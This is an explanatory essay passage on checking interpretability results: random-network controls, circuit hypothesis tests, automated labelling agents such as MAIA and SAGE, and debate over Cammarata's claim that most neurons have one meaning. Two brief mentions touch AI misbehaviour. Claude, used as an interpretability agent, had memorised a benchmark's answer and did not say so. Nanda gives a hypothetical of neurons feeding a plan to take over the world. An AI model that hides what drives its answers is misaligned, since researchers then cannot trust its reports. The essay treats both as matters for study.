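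Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one control, they fixed the features' directions at random values. In another, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. Labels for these restricted SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The second control still leaves considerable room for learning, though, because a direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 can have a learned part of length 0.6. That is large in a layer of 2,304 numbers, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular.

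### What an untrained network passes along

High scores on an untrained network can be valid. A random layer's weights are meaningless but fixed, so "sparrow" always enters as the same list of numbers and produces a similar output each time, with some influence from the words before it. An SAE can give that output its own feature, which fires on "sparrow" and is correctly labeled "the word 'sparrow'". Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may be describing this simple computation faithfully.

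If an untrained network has a component that fires on "sparrow" just as reliably as the trained network's component, the control refutes the claim that training built the response, since training wasn't needed to produce one. The trained network's component may still respond to sparrows, and the network may still use it. The conclusion also depends on which parts of the network the researcher randomized.

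| Control that does as well as the trained network | Claim that loses its support |
|---|---|
| The same search with random sets of words | The component fits animals better than a lucky component fits any set of words |
| All weights random | Training built the response |
| Embeddings kept, other weights random | The layers after the embeddings built the response |
| A copy saved early in training | The rest of training built the response |

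For the invented component, comparing the contrast pairs would be more useful than comparing label scores. In the trained network, meaning raised the activation by 3.8 and the presence of an animal word raised it by 0.8. If the best component in an untrained network showed effects of 0.3 for meaning and 3.5 for the word, it would fit B (an animal word occurs, whatever its sense), and training would explain the trained component's sensitivity to meaning. If the untrained component instead showed an effect of 2.0 for meaning, the researcher should suspect that other words in the sentences, such as "barn", reveal the meaning, since an untrained network can pass that information along too.

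### Testing against many random networks

One untrained network could be unusual, so a researcher needs several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomized ones, and computes

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A Bonferroni correction over 10,000 components would require about 200,000 networks. The researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the best component in the trained network with the best component in each randomized one, because every network then has the same opportunity to produce a high score by chance.

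The paper's simplest example is a BERT model with random weights. Some summaries of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 0.05 level. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations, as it did for the salmon, but it doesn't remove effects that are much larger than chance and no larger than in a random network. Probes for sentiment clearly beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomized copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the embeddings and survives the random layers.

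Another experiment measured what training adds. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates from the embeddings of their names in a small Pythia model, and about 38% from the output of the last of a series of random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. The model had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained, but comparing the probe with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

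*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a broader framework in which an explanation is a simplified model of the network. Researchers should state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They should then report the remaining error and the uncertainty, and compare the result with suitable controls.

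Two explanations may do equally well on all the stated questions. In the paper's example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only one of the components, whichever it is, predicts every output. To tell such a circuit from the full one, a researcher must set the missing component to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the smaller circuit predicts 0. Interpretations A (the text refers to an animal) and B can be tied in the same way, so even if both beat every randomized network, the researcher would still need to test "cuckoo clock" to tell them apart.

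### Circuits compared with random circuits

A circuit is also found by searching, often among thousands of connections. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two came from small networks that researchers had built from known programs, and four came from trained language models. Among the four, one circuit completes names in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and another picks a later year after "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". The other two are an "induction" circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and a "docstring" circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the description of a piece of code.

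Shi and colleagues' more lenient test runs the circuit with the rest of the model patched and checks whether its output is closer to the full model's than the outputs of random circuits are. They drew 100 random circuits and required significant evidence that the real one beats more than 90% of such circuits. To pass, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100, because a circuit that beats exactly 90% of random circuits would win 95 or more times with probability 5.8%, but 96 or more times with probability only 2.4%. The circuits for names and years passed even against random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The other two passed against random circuits 30% as large as the model, so luck is a poor explanation for any of the four results.

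Under the stricter tests, an ideal circuit does the task as well as the full model, leaves nothing relevant to the task in the rest of the model, and has no unnecessary connections. The two built circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the last two, and the docstring circuit passed only the last. The circuits for names and years passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the names circuit and 50% from the years circuit with little effect on how well each matched the model.

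Passing one of these strict tests means only that the test found no fault, so a test that often misses faults is easier to pass. The Bonferroni correction makes the circuit more likely to pass, because it requires stronger evidence to declare any one connection unnecessary. Shi and colleagues say that they did not study how often the first two tests miss a real fault.

They also found that, for names and years, patching the circuit alone did more damage than patching the entire model. This didn't happen when they set activations to zero instead, so the amount of damage partly reflects the replacement values, not just the circuit's importance.

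## Automated testing, and tests with a known answer

A researcher could test the invented "animal" component by hand in an afternoon, but an SAE can have a million features. Some researchers now use software agents for the whole procedure. In these programs, a language model chooses the next step, runs other programs to carry it out and reads the results. The labelling pipeline that Paulo and colleagues describe ends once a label has a score, whereas an agent can use a failed test to write a better label.

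### How an agent tests a label

For the invented component, an agent might work like this:

1. Propose: it reads the sentences that activate the component most strongly and writes the label "refers to an animal".
2. Generate: it writes sentences that should activate the component if the label is right ("The heron waded ashore") and others that should not ("Of all the clocks in the shop, she chose the cuckoo clock").
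3. Measure: a program runs the network on these sentences and returns the activations.
4. Revise: if the component fires on the clock, the agent changes the label, perhaps to "contains an animal word", and goes back to step 2.
5. Stop: it reports a label when the results agree with its predictions or when it runs out of rounds.

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built MAIA, an early agent of this kind for neurons in image models. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a model that reads text and images, to write short programs that fetch the 15 photographs that most activate a neuron, generate new pictures from a description, or edit a picture, for example by replacing a dog with a lion. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) reuses most of this design. *AnyBottle* (2026) also labels visual concepts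 with a version of MAIA. Its agent has instructions to stop when it is confident and must conclude after 25 rounds. An agent can meet either condition without trying an input that might refute its label.

### Select, Hypothesize and Verify

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler system for neurons near the output of image classifiers. It starts by deciding which neurons are worth labelling. For each neuron, it records the activations on a large set of photographs and computes

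ratio = 99th percentile of the activations / median activation

The system keeps neurons whose 99th percentile is more than 10 times their median. A neuron with a median of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of 3 has a ratio of 15, so the system keeps it. If the median were 0.9, the ratio would be 3.3, and the system would leave the neuron unlabeled, treating it as having no clear preference. The rule would also exclude a neuron that responds equally strongly to a concept found in most of the photographs.

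For each remaining neuron, the system takes the 20 photographs with the highest activations, crops them to the most active region and groups similar crops. CLIP then picks the two concepts from a fixed list that best match each group. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars can therefore get separate labels for each.

The system tests a label by using an image generator to create new pictures of the concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original photographs did. For neuron 162 of one classifier, the system proposed the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so it rejected "small round beards".

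In ResNet-50, the labels had a mean activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods tested. But the system computes that mean after discarding labels with below-average rates. If four labels had rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, their mean would be 0.6, and discarding the last two would raise it to 0.85 without improving any label. When Ji and colleagues left out this verification step, the mean was 72.87%, so the step accounts for nearly half of the lead over CLIP-Dissect. Discarding bad labels is useful, but the system never revises them.

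The image generator may also cause a low rate. The mean fell to 75.45% for a classifier of satellite images, which the generator draws poorly.

The activation rate is a form of recall, so, as with the neuron for pets, it can't show that a label is too narrow. If neuron 162 fired on every dog, the label "curly dense coat" would score just as well. To check for this, Ji and colleagues would also need pictures of dogs with short, straight coats, but their verification step uses only pictures that should activate the neuron.

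### What MAIA and SAGE report

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three image models. They compared its labels with those of MILAN, an earlier method that uses only the photographs that activate a neuron most, and with those of eight human researchers who had the same tools as MAIA. GPT-4 used the labels to write descriptions of pictures that should activate the neuron and of neutral pictures. The table gives the neuron's average activation on the pictures that should activate it.

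| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA's labels were better than MILAN's and close to the researchers' in two of the three models. But the researchers labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so the last column is an average over fewer neurons. The neutral pictures were easy negatives, such as a red bus for the label "intricate masks".

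A practical test gives stronger evidence that MAIA's experiments are useful. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds in which each breed usually appeared against the same kind of background, then tested it on pictures with the backgrounds switched. It got 73.1% right. They had MAIA examine 50 of the classifier's neurons and pick those that responded to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier that used only the 22 neurons MAIA picked got 83.7% right. When a standard statistical method picked 22 neurons using the same biased pictures, the result was 75.7%. That method reached 86.5% with unbiased pictures, which MAIA never saw.

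Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent that explains SAE features in language models. GPT-5 reads ten texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature and measures the activation. It can then accept the explanation, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try a different sentence. It stops when it has accepted or rejected every explanation or reached a turn limit. A final review can lead to more tests, up to three times. If several explanations survive, the label can include them all, as a polysemantic feature requires.

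Some of these tests clearly improved on the labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written labels for features. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", which didn't activate it, and narrowed the label to "can't". In a test like the cuckoo-clock one, SAGE tried "He turned the lock on the door" on a feature that responds to locks in computer code, and the sentence didn't activate it.

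Han and colleagues evaluated 120 features from three language models, ten from each of four layers per model. They had a language model write sentences from each label and counted a sentence as a success if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest original example. Averaged over all layers, the success rate was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.59 for SAGE's. Simulation scores differed much less, at 0.64 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.71 for SAGE's.

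The larger gain is partly due to the choice of measure. While refining a label, SAGE looks for sentences that activate the feature, and the success rate rewards such sentences. They are easy to write from a label that names one specific word, even if the feature also responds to many other words.

| | Select, Hypothesize and Verify | MAIA | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when a label fails | The system discards it | The agent can revise it | The agent revises, retests or rejects it |
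| Inputs that should not activate the component | None | Left to the agent | The instructions require at least one hypothesis about them |
| Main score | Share of generated pictures that activate the neuron | Average activation on generated pictures | Share of generated sentences that activate the feature |

All three main scores measure responses to inputs that fit the label, so none of them falls if the component also fires on many inputs that don't.

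### Describing a monkey's neurons

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied a similar procedure to neurons in the macaque visual cortex. They studied V1, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, and V4, a later area. They tested their descriptions of the neurons on a "digital twin", a neural network trained on recordings from monkeys to predict how strongly each neuron responds to a picture.

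For each neuron, they used the twin to find which 15 of 1.2 million photographs activate it most and which 15 activate it least. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, captioned each photograph in detail, then used the captions to write one description of what excites the neuron and another of what suppresses it. One V4 neuron, for example, seems to prefer something round and glossy with a bright highlight, like an eye. An image generator then drew new pictures from the descriptions. The descriptions were often vague about where things should be, so Lad and colleagues also rotated, resized and moved each picture to find the version with the strongest effect on the twin. They did the same with random photographs as a control.

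| Test | Neurons | Passed with pictures from the description | Passed with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4: excited above the 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4: suppressed below the 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1: excited above the 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1: suppressed below the 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The percentiles refer to each neuron's predicted responses to ordinary photographs. A neuron passed if its best picture reached the chosen percentile. This test is generous because each picture gives the neuron another chance to pass, but luck can't explain the results. In V4, 84.4% of neurons passed even at the 99th percentile. With 20 independent random pictures per neuron, about 18% would be expected to pass (1 − 0.99²⁰), before any rotating or moving of the pictures.

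The suppression test is also useful because a description of what excites a neuron leaves out what must be absent, as Hesse and colleagues found in image classifiers. It worked much less well in V1, possibly because V1 neurons respond to details such as the exact angle of an edge, which are hard to describe or to draw from a description.

These results show that the descriptions fit the twin, but not that the same pictures would excite or suppress the monkeys' neurons, because Lad and colleagues did not show the pictures to monkeys. They kept only neurons whose average responses the twin predicted with a correlation above 0.4, which left 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 52% in V4. At a correlation of 0.4, the twin accounts for only 16% of the variation in a neuron's average responses (0.4²), so a picture could excite or suppress the twin's version of a neuron only because of the twin's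 errors. In V4, the twin computes each neuron's response as a weighted sum of activations in an image classifier. The descriptions could therefore accurately describe directions in that classifier and still be wrong about some of the neurons.

Another problem is that the photographs came from ImageNet, which was also used to train the classifier inside the V4 twin and probably overlaps with the training data of the captioning model and the image generator. These models may all be good at the same kinds of picture. The random photographs came from ImageNet too, so this overlap doesn't explain why the descriptions did so much better, but the descriptions might fail on drawings or scientific images. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar twins made predictions that held up in living animals, and they call direct experiments an essential next step.

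They describe the method as closed-loop, but each stage runs only once and a failed test doesn't change the description.

### Components that somebody built

Nobody knows for certain what a neuron in a trained network represents, so researchers can't check an agent's label against a known answer unless they build the component themselves. *FIND* (2023) is a collection of functions built for this purpose. The functions imitate parts of real networks and come with descriptions of what they do. An agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and writes its own description, which researchers can compare with the correct one.

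According to MIT's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an agent could infer the structure of such functions but needed to capture local details better. If a function returns 3x + 2 except when x is between 10 and 12, where it returns 0, an agent that tests only 1, 5, 20 and 100 will miss the exception because 3x + 2 is correct for all four inputs. Similarly, an agent might correctly label a feature "animals" but never discover that the feature doesn't activate on sparrows, a gap that absorption can cause.

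Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons to test MAIA, using a program that finds named objects in pictures. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as dogs or cars. A third kind responds to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the correct description and two labels, and chose the label that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the human researchers' 53% of the time. These percentages don't measure how often MAIA was right, because the judges had to choose a label even if both were wrong.

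Other tests use whole networks with a known circuit. Tracr compiles a short program into a network's weights, so its users know what each component does. InterpBench is a set of networks trained to carry out known programs in chosen components and to keep the other components from affecting the output. Their weights come from training, so they look more like an ordinary network's weights than Tracr's do.

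### Published circuits as an answer key

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) instead took their answers from what human experts had already written about six circuits in trained language models. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, ran an average of 14 experiments on each component. It didn't do consistently better than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked once for an explanation. This is a fairer test of the loop than comparing MAIA with MILAN, since MAIA also had a much stronger model. SAGE did better than its baseline when both used GPT-5, which suggests that experiments can help, at least on a measure that resembles the experiments.

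The experts' descriptions aren't always reliable either. One component in a small Pythia model had the published label "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent graded against that label would have lost marks for describing the component differently.

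They also found that Claude had memorized one of the answers. When they asked about the circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, it listed specific components and their roles without running any experiments. Claude had not mentioned this while analysing the circuit. To test how much it relied on memory, they mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so Claude wasn't relying only on memory. Below that level accuracy changed little, either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern in the results.

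Their proposed alternative needs no answer key. If two attention heads (parts of an attention layer) do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. Haklay and colleagues therefore used the size of the change as a distance between heads, and checked whether the heads an agent grouped together were close. For each head, the score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

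where a is its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means a tight group, and a negative score means the head would fit better elsewhere. Across five of the circuits, the experts' groups averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18.

The agent therefore found some real structure, but usually less than the experts did. But the score measures only the grouping. An agent that correctly grouped the heads that copy names and labelled them "verb detectors" would get the same score as one that labelled them correctly.

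### Looking for confirmation

Agents can also choose tests that their current label is likely to pass. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe a case in which MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the original photographs. MAIA ran no further tests and gave the neuron an overly specific label based on that one picture.

Whether such tests can reveal a mistake depends on what is wrong with the label.

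| Label | What the component fires on | Inputs that fit the label | Inputs just outside the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "birds" | Only sparrows | Many fail to activate it, which reveals the error | None activate it, as the label predicts |
| "sparrows" | All birds | All activate it, as the label predicts | Some activate it, which reveals the error |

SAGE's label "negative contractions" was too broad, and SAGE could correct it to "can't" by testing other negative contractions. MAIA's label was too narrow, so more underwater pictures would not have corrected it.

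Adding inputs that shouldn't activate the component helps only if they include hard negatives. Suppose an agent guesses interpretation A (the text refers to an animal) and tests it only on sentences about dogs, herons, trains and weather. The results will fit interpretation B (an animal word occurs, whatever its sense) equally well.

MAIA has a partial safeguard, since it can have a separate copy of GPT-4V describe the pictures without being shown MAIA's current guess. SAGE tests several explanations at once. A stricter rule would forbid an agent from stopping until it has named at least one rival interpretation and tested inputs for which the two predict different results. Researchers can also use an agent's log to count how many of its tests could have contradicted its final label.

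### From built components to trained ones

An agent that succeeds on built components may still do badly on trained ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues could build artificial neurons only for concepts that their object-finding program recognizes, so they couldn't imitate neurons that detect edges, or ones that respond to a pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. A trained neuron may also have no correct description in a few ordinary words, whereas each artificial neuron has one because its builders started from it.

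Circuits show a similar gap. Only those that researchers built, and none of those found in trained models, passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. The published descriptions of the circuits in trained models may be incomplete, or the computation in trained networks may not separate so neatly into circuits.

InterpBench narrows this gap, but its networks still learn to match a known program, whereas ordinary training only rewards good predictions. Published circuits come from ordinary training, but their descriptions may be wrong, and an agent may have memorized them. V1 has similar advantages and drawbacks. Neuroscientists have known for decades that its neurons respond to edges at particular angles, and Lad and colleagues count the mention of such edges in their descriptions as a success. A more demanding check would compare the angle in each neuron's description with the angle measured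 in the animal.

Failures on built components are easier to interpret. If an agent can try any number and still misses that a function returns 0 between 10 and 12, it will probably miss similar exceptions in a trained network. There, it doesn't know which inputs to try, and nobody can tell it afterwards what it missed.

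## The cat-and-car neuron, interpreted twice

Nobody designed neuron 4e:55 of the image classifier InceptionV1, so there is no correct answer to compare its label with. In 2020, the researchers who had studied InceptionV1 most closely described the neuron as responding to a mixture of unrelated things. Six years later, one of them concluded that it detects a single shape.

### Cat faces, cat legs and car fronts

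In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues used 4e:55 as their example of a polysemantic neuron. They wrote that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and not to anything these have in common. The example caught on, and in 2023 an introduction for general readers, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, used it to explain why neurons are so hard to interpret.

Such neurons were a serious problem for Olah and colleagues, who hoped to understand networks by studying the weights between neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them could apply to any of 25 pairs of meanings, and a researcher can't consider the pairs one at a time.

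Their evidence about 4e:55 comes from feature visualization, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a picture to raise a neuron's activation. They consider this causal evidence because everything in the finished picture is there to make the neuron fire more. The pictures for 4e:55 contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. They refer readers to an earlier article, *Feature Visualization*, for details.

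The program can also make several pictures together and score them higher for differing from one another. *What are polysemantic neurons?*, an introductory explanation, relies on pictures made this way. Cat faces, cars and furry legs each activated the neuron strongly on their own, and none of the pictures showed "whatever it is that cats and cars share".

Different pictures are weaker evidence of unrelated meanings than they seem when the program that makes them rewards differences. Such a program would also produce a dog, a horse and a sparrow for a neuron that simply represents animals. Each picture may contain a shared property along with much else. The whiskers are more informative, because they would not have helped activate the neuron if it responded only to a property unrelated to whiskers.

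### Snakes and ferrets

*What are polysemantic neurons*, which seems to be a later version of the same explanation, describes a test. If the neuron represented "sleekness", pictures generated to activate it should also contain other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. Researchers had supposedly run "experiments like this" on similar neurons and found that they activate only on cats and cars.

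The passage doesn't name the researchers or the experiments, and there seems to be no published test of 4e:55 on snakes or ferrets. It probably refers to the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, since both describe generating many different images that strongly activate the neuron. In that case, nobody tested the neuron on ferrets. A program searched for images that activate it as strongly as possible, and none of them happened to contain a ferret, which is little evidence about whether ferrets activate it moderately.

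Even a proper test with ferrets would rule out only sleekness. The claim in *Zoom In* covers every property that cats and cars might share, and no one can test them all. A forum copy of the explanation by AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, says more cautiously that there is no shared feature "as far as anyone can tell".

### A V shape

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" on the website of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reports that he presented it as a working hypothesis. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary that quotes the essay at length, includes his account of the discovery. He opened the grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time, spent a few seconds asking what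 one thing they might all show. He saw a V almost at once, since a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both narrow to a point.

Other puzzling neurons had turned out to have simple descriptions before. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an area and blurred detail on the other. They came to think these neurons help the network find the edges of objects in front of an out-of-focus background.

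Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect one pose across cars, dogs and other objects. When he can't understand a neuron, he asks how he would describe it without using groups of nouns.

Three news reports describe how the neuron responds to other images. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

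These results differ greatly in how risky they were for the V-shape interpretation. The table compares it with the interpretation from 2020.

| Image | V shape | Unrelated mixture of cats and cars | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of a pool table | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| V-shaped flames | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| Nose of a bullet train | Fires | May fire, as a shiny vehicle front | Fires |
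| Fox's face | Fires | May fire, as a furry face with whiskers | Fires |
| Dobermann's face | Unclear | Silent | Silent |
| Snail's shell | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Only the pool table and the flames clearly distinguish the two interpretations. Both predict that the neuron won't activate on the snail's shell. The dobermann is a difficult case for the V-shape interpretation, because its head is long and narrow, and someone could easily have predicted that it would activate a neuron for pointed things. Unless Cammarata defines how sharp a V has to be, he could count either result in his favour.

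The two good results are also stronger evidence if he chose the images before measuring the activations. Suppose 1% of all photographs activate the neuron above the chosen threshold for reasons unrelated to pointedness. Anyone who searches 1,000 photographs of pointed objects will find about ten that activate it, whatever it represents. A fairer test would compare the share of pointed objects that activate the neuron with the share of similar but rounded objects that do. The inhibition by round shapes helps distinguish the two interpretations, because there is no obvious reason to expect it if the neuron represents a mixture of cats and cars.

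Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the revision makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common underlying feature. This is a different claim from a V shape alone, and it fits the whiskers better. If the neuron responds to a V and also to details of cats and cars, a round-faced cat might activate it without refuting the new claim. Like any label an author revises, the new claim needs its own predictions and new images to test them on.

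### The "pr" neuron

Another of Cammarata's examples comes from a frontier language model. He found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on URLs in Base64, a code that rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded URLs and the translated Bengali both contained "pr" words.

This is a better test than the cat and car images. Cammarata already had the label "pr" from the neuron's main activations, and the stray examples could have decoded to anything. But he got the label "V shape" from the same images it was supposed to explain.

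The test still has a weakness, because a long URL has a fair chance of containing "product" or "profile" somewhere. It therefore matters whether the neuron fires on the characters that encode "pr". A new test could use the fact that Base64 encodes three characters at a time. The code for "product" starts with "cHJv", but the code for "/product" starts with "L3By", because the slash shifts the other letters along. A neuron that responds only to the string "cHJ" would not fire on the second. The neuron should also not fire on words without "pr", such as "tomato", whose code starts with "dG9t".

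A similar test in Bengali can check whether the neuron responds to a word's sound or to its English translation. The neuron should fire on "prothom" ("first") written in Bengali script if it responds to sound, and on "dam" ("price") if it responds to translation.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata gives several reasons why a neuron may look polysemantic: poor tools, poor explanations, a network that has learned badly, superposition, and what he calls recursive generalization. In the last of these, a neuron's meaning extends during training to related cases, and may extend from those to others. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He thinks most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity arises this way.

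Superposition puts unrelated meanings on the same neuron, whereas in recursive generalization the meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. A researcher can test for the difference by saving copies of the network during training. If recursive generalization is the right explanation, the neuron should respond first to "iy", then to "diy", and last to "do it yourself". Superposition gives no reason to expect that order, or any intermediate step linking the first meaning to the last.

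Without such a check, chains of this kind are too easy to construct. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay about Cammarata's work, invents a neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships, insulin and other things that all turn out to be made in Italy. The example is meant to show how people can miss the logic of a strange grouping. But a person with enough imagination can find something in common between nearly any two things, even if they share a neuron for no reason.

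Other neurons can be treated the same way. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared a month after Cammarata's essay, cites three polysemantic neurons that Dreyer and others had found in ResNet50, another image classifier. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, and the third to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge. It takes only a few seconds to notice that a lipstick and a boar's snout are both blunt cylinders. "Blunt cylinder" might be correct, in which case the neuron should fire on wine corks but not on a boar seen from behind. Until somebody tests this, the description is a guess that fits two groups of pictures.

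### What the audits count

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata also used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and judged that about 70% have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

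A pole is one end of a neuron's range. The simple neurons described at the start never output a negative number, but neurons in models like Qwen3 multiply two quantities, and the product can be positive or negative. A researcher can therefore read the inputs with the highest and most negative activations as two separate lists.

Counting poles gives higher figures than counting neurons. If every neuron responded positively to birds and negatively to tax law, every pole would have one job but no neuron would. Even if we ignore that problem and only require each of a neuron's two poles to have one main job, 90% of poles corresponds to 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), assuming the two poles are independent.

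Some press coverage compared these results with a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata worked on the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *I Can See Everything* warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The models differ, one figure counts neurons and the other counts poles, and the tools have improved a great deal.

Comparing 1.7% with the 70% for GPT-2 XL removes the difference in models, but the two figures still use different criteria, which matters more. The 1.7% consists of 5,203 neurons whose labels accounted for more than half of the variation in activation. This requires a correlation of about 0.7 between the activations predicted from the label and the true ones (0.7² ≈ 0.5). A neuron can have one main meaning and a much lower correlation. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 of a million words, and 700 of those 1,000 fit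 its label. Most people would agree that it has one main meaning. But if the label also fits 1,300 words on which the neuron doesn't fire, the correlation is only 0.49, and the label accounts for 24% of the variation.

The new audits test whether a neuron has a main meaning, while the old scores measured how well a written label predicts the neuron's behaviour. The audits could give 70% and the scores 1.7% even if nothing had changed in between. To measure progress, Cammarata could score his new labels for the 500 neurons the same way as the old ones.

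A random sample of 500 puts the 70% within about 4 percentage points of the true share, so sampling error matters less than the judgements behind the figure. Someone has to decide when an offshoot is small, when two jobs are related and how weak an activation can be before it stops counting. HeadTopics notes that the figures depend on such thresholds. Audits with AI tools carry a further risk, because language models are very good at suggesting what two things have in common.

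### What the critics say

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay is too loose in how it defines a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The essay gives him some grounds for this, because Cammarata recommends assuming that a neuron's several meanings belong together, since the network presumably groups them for a reason. Cammarata may be right about the network, but somebody who used the "do it yourself" neuron to find texts about home repairs would still also get texts with unrelated words containing "iy".

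Chris Potts of Stanford University objected that a large number of examples can't replace rigorous evaluation. He co-wrote *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL on new sentences and found many errors. No one has yet published a comparable test of Cammarata's labels.

A third objection is that explaining neurons one at a time leaves out how they work together in circuits. HeadTopics attributes this objection to Nanda, while other coverage attributes it to the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton. Nanda gave Hindustan Times a deliberately odd example, in which a neuron that represents pointed objects contributes to a plan for taking over the world whenever it fires together with a representation of socks. Even a perfect label for each of these components would not reveal what they do together.

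Cammarata's essay already partly answers this objection. He now thinks of neurons less as nouns than as "control flow", gates that let some information through and block the rest. He also argues that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He therefore expects it to be easier to work out the whole network first and then look for the parts involved in deception than to pull a "deception" component out of neurons nobody understands. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

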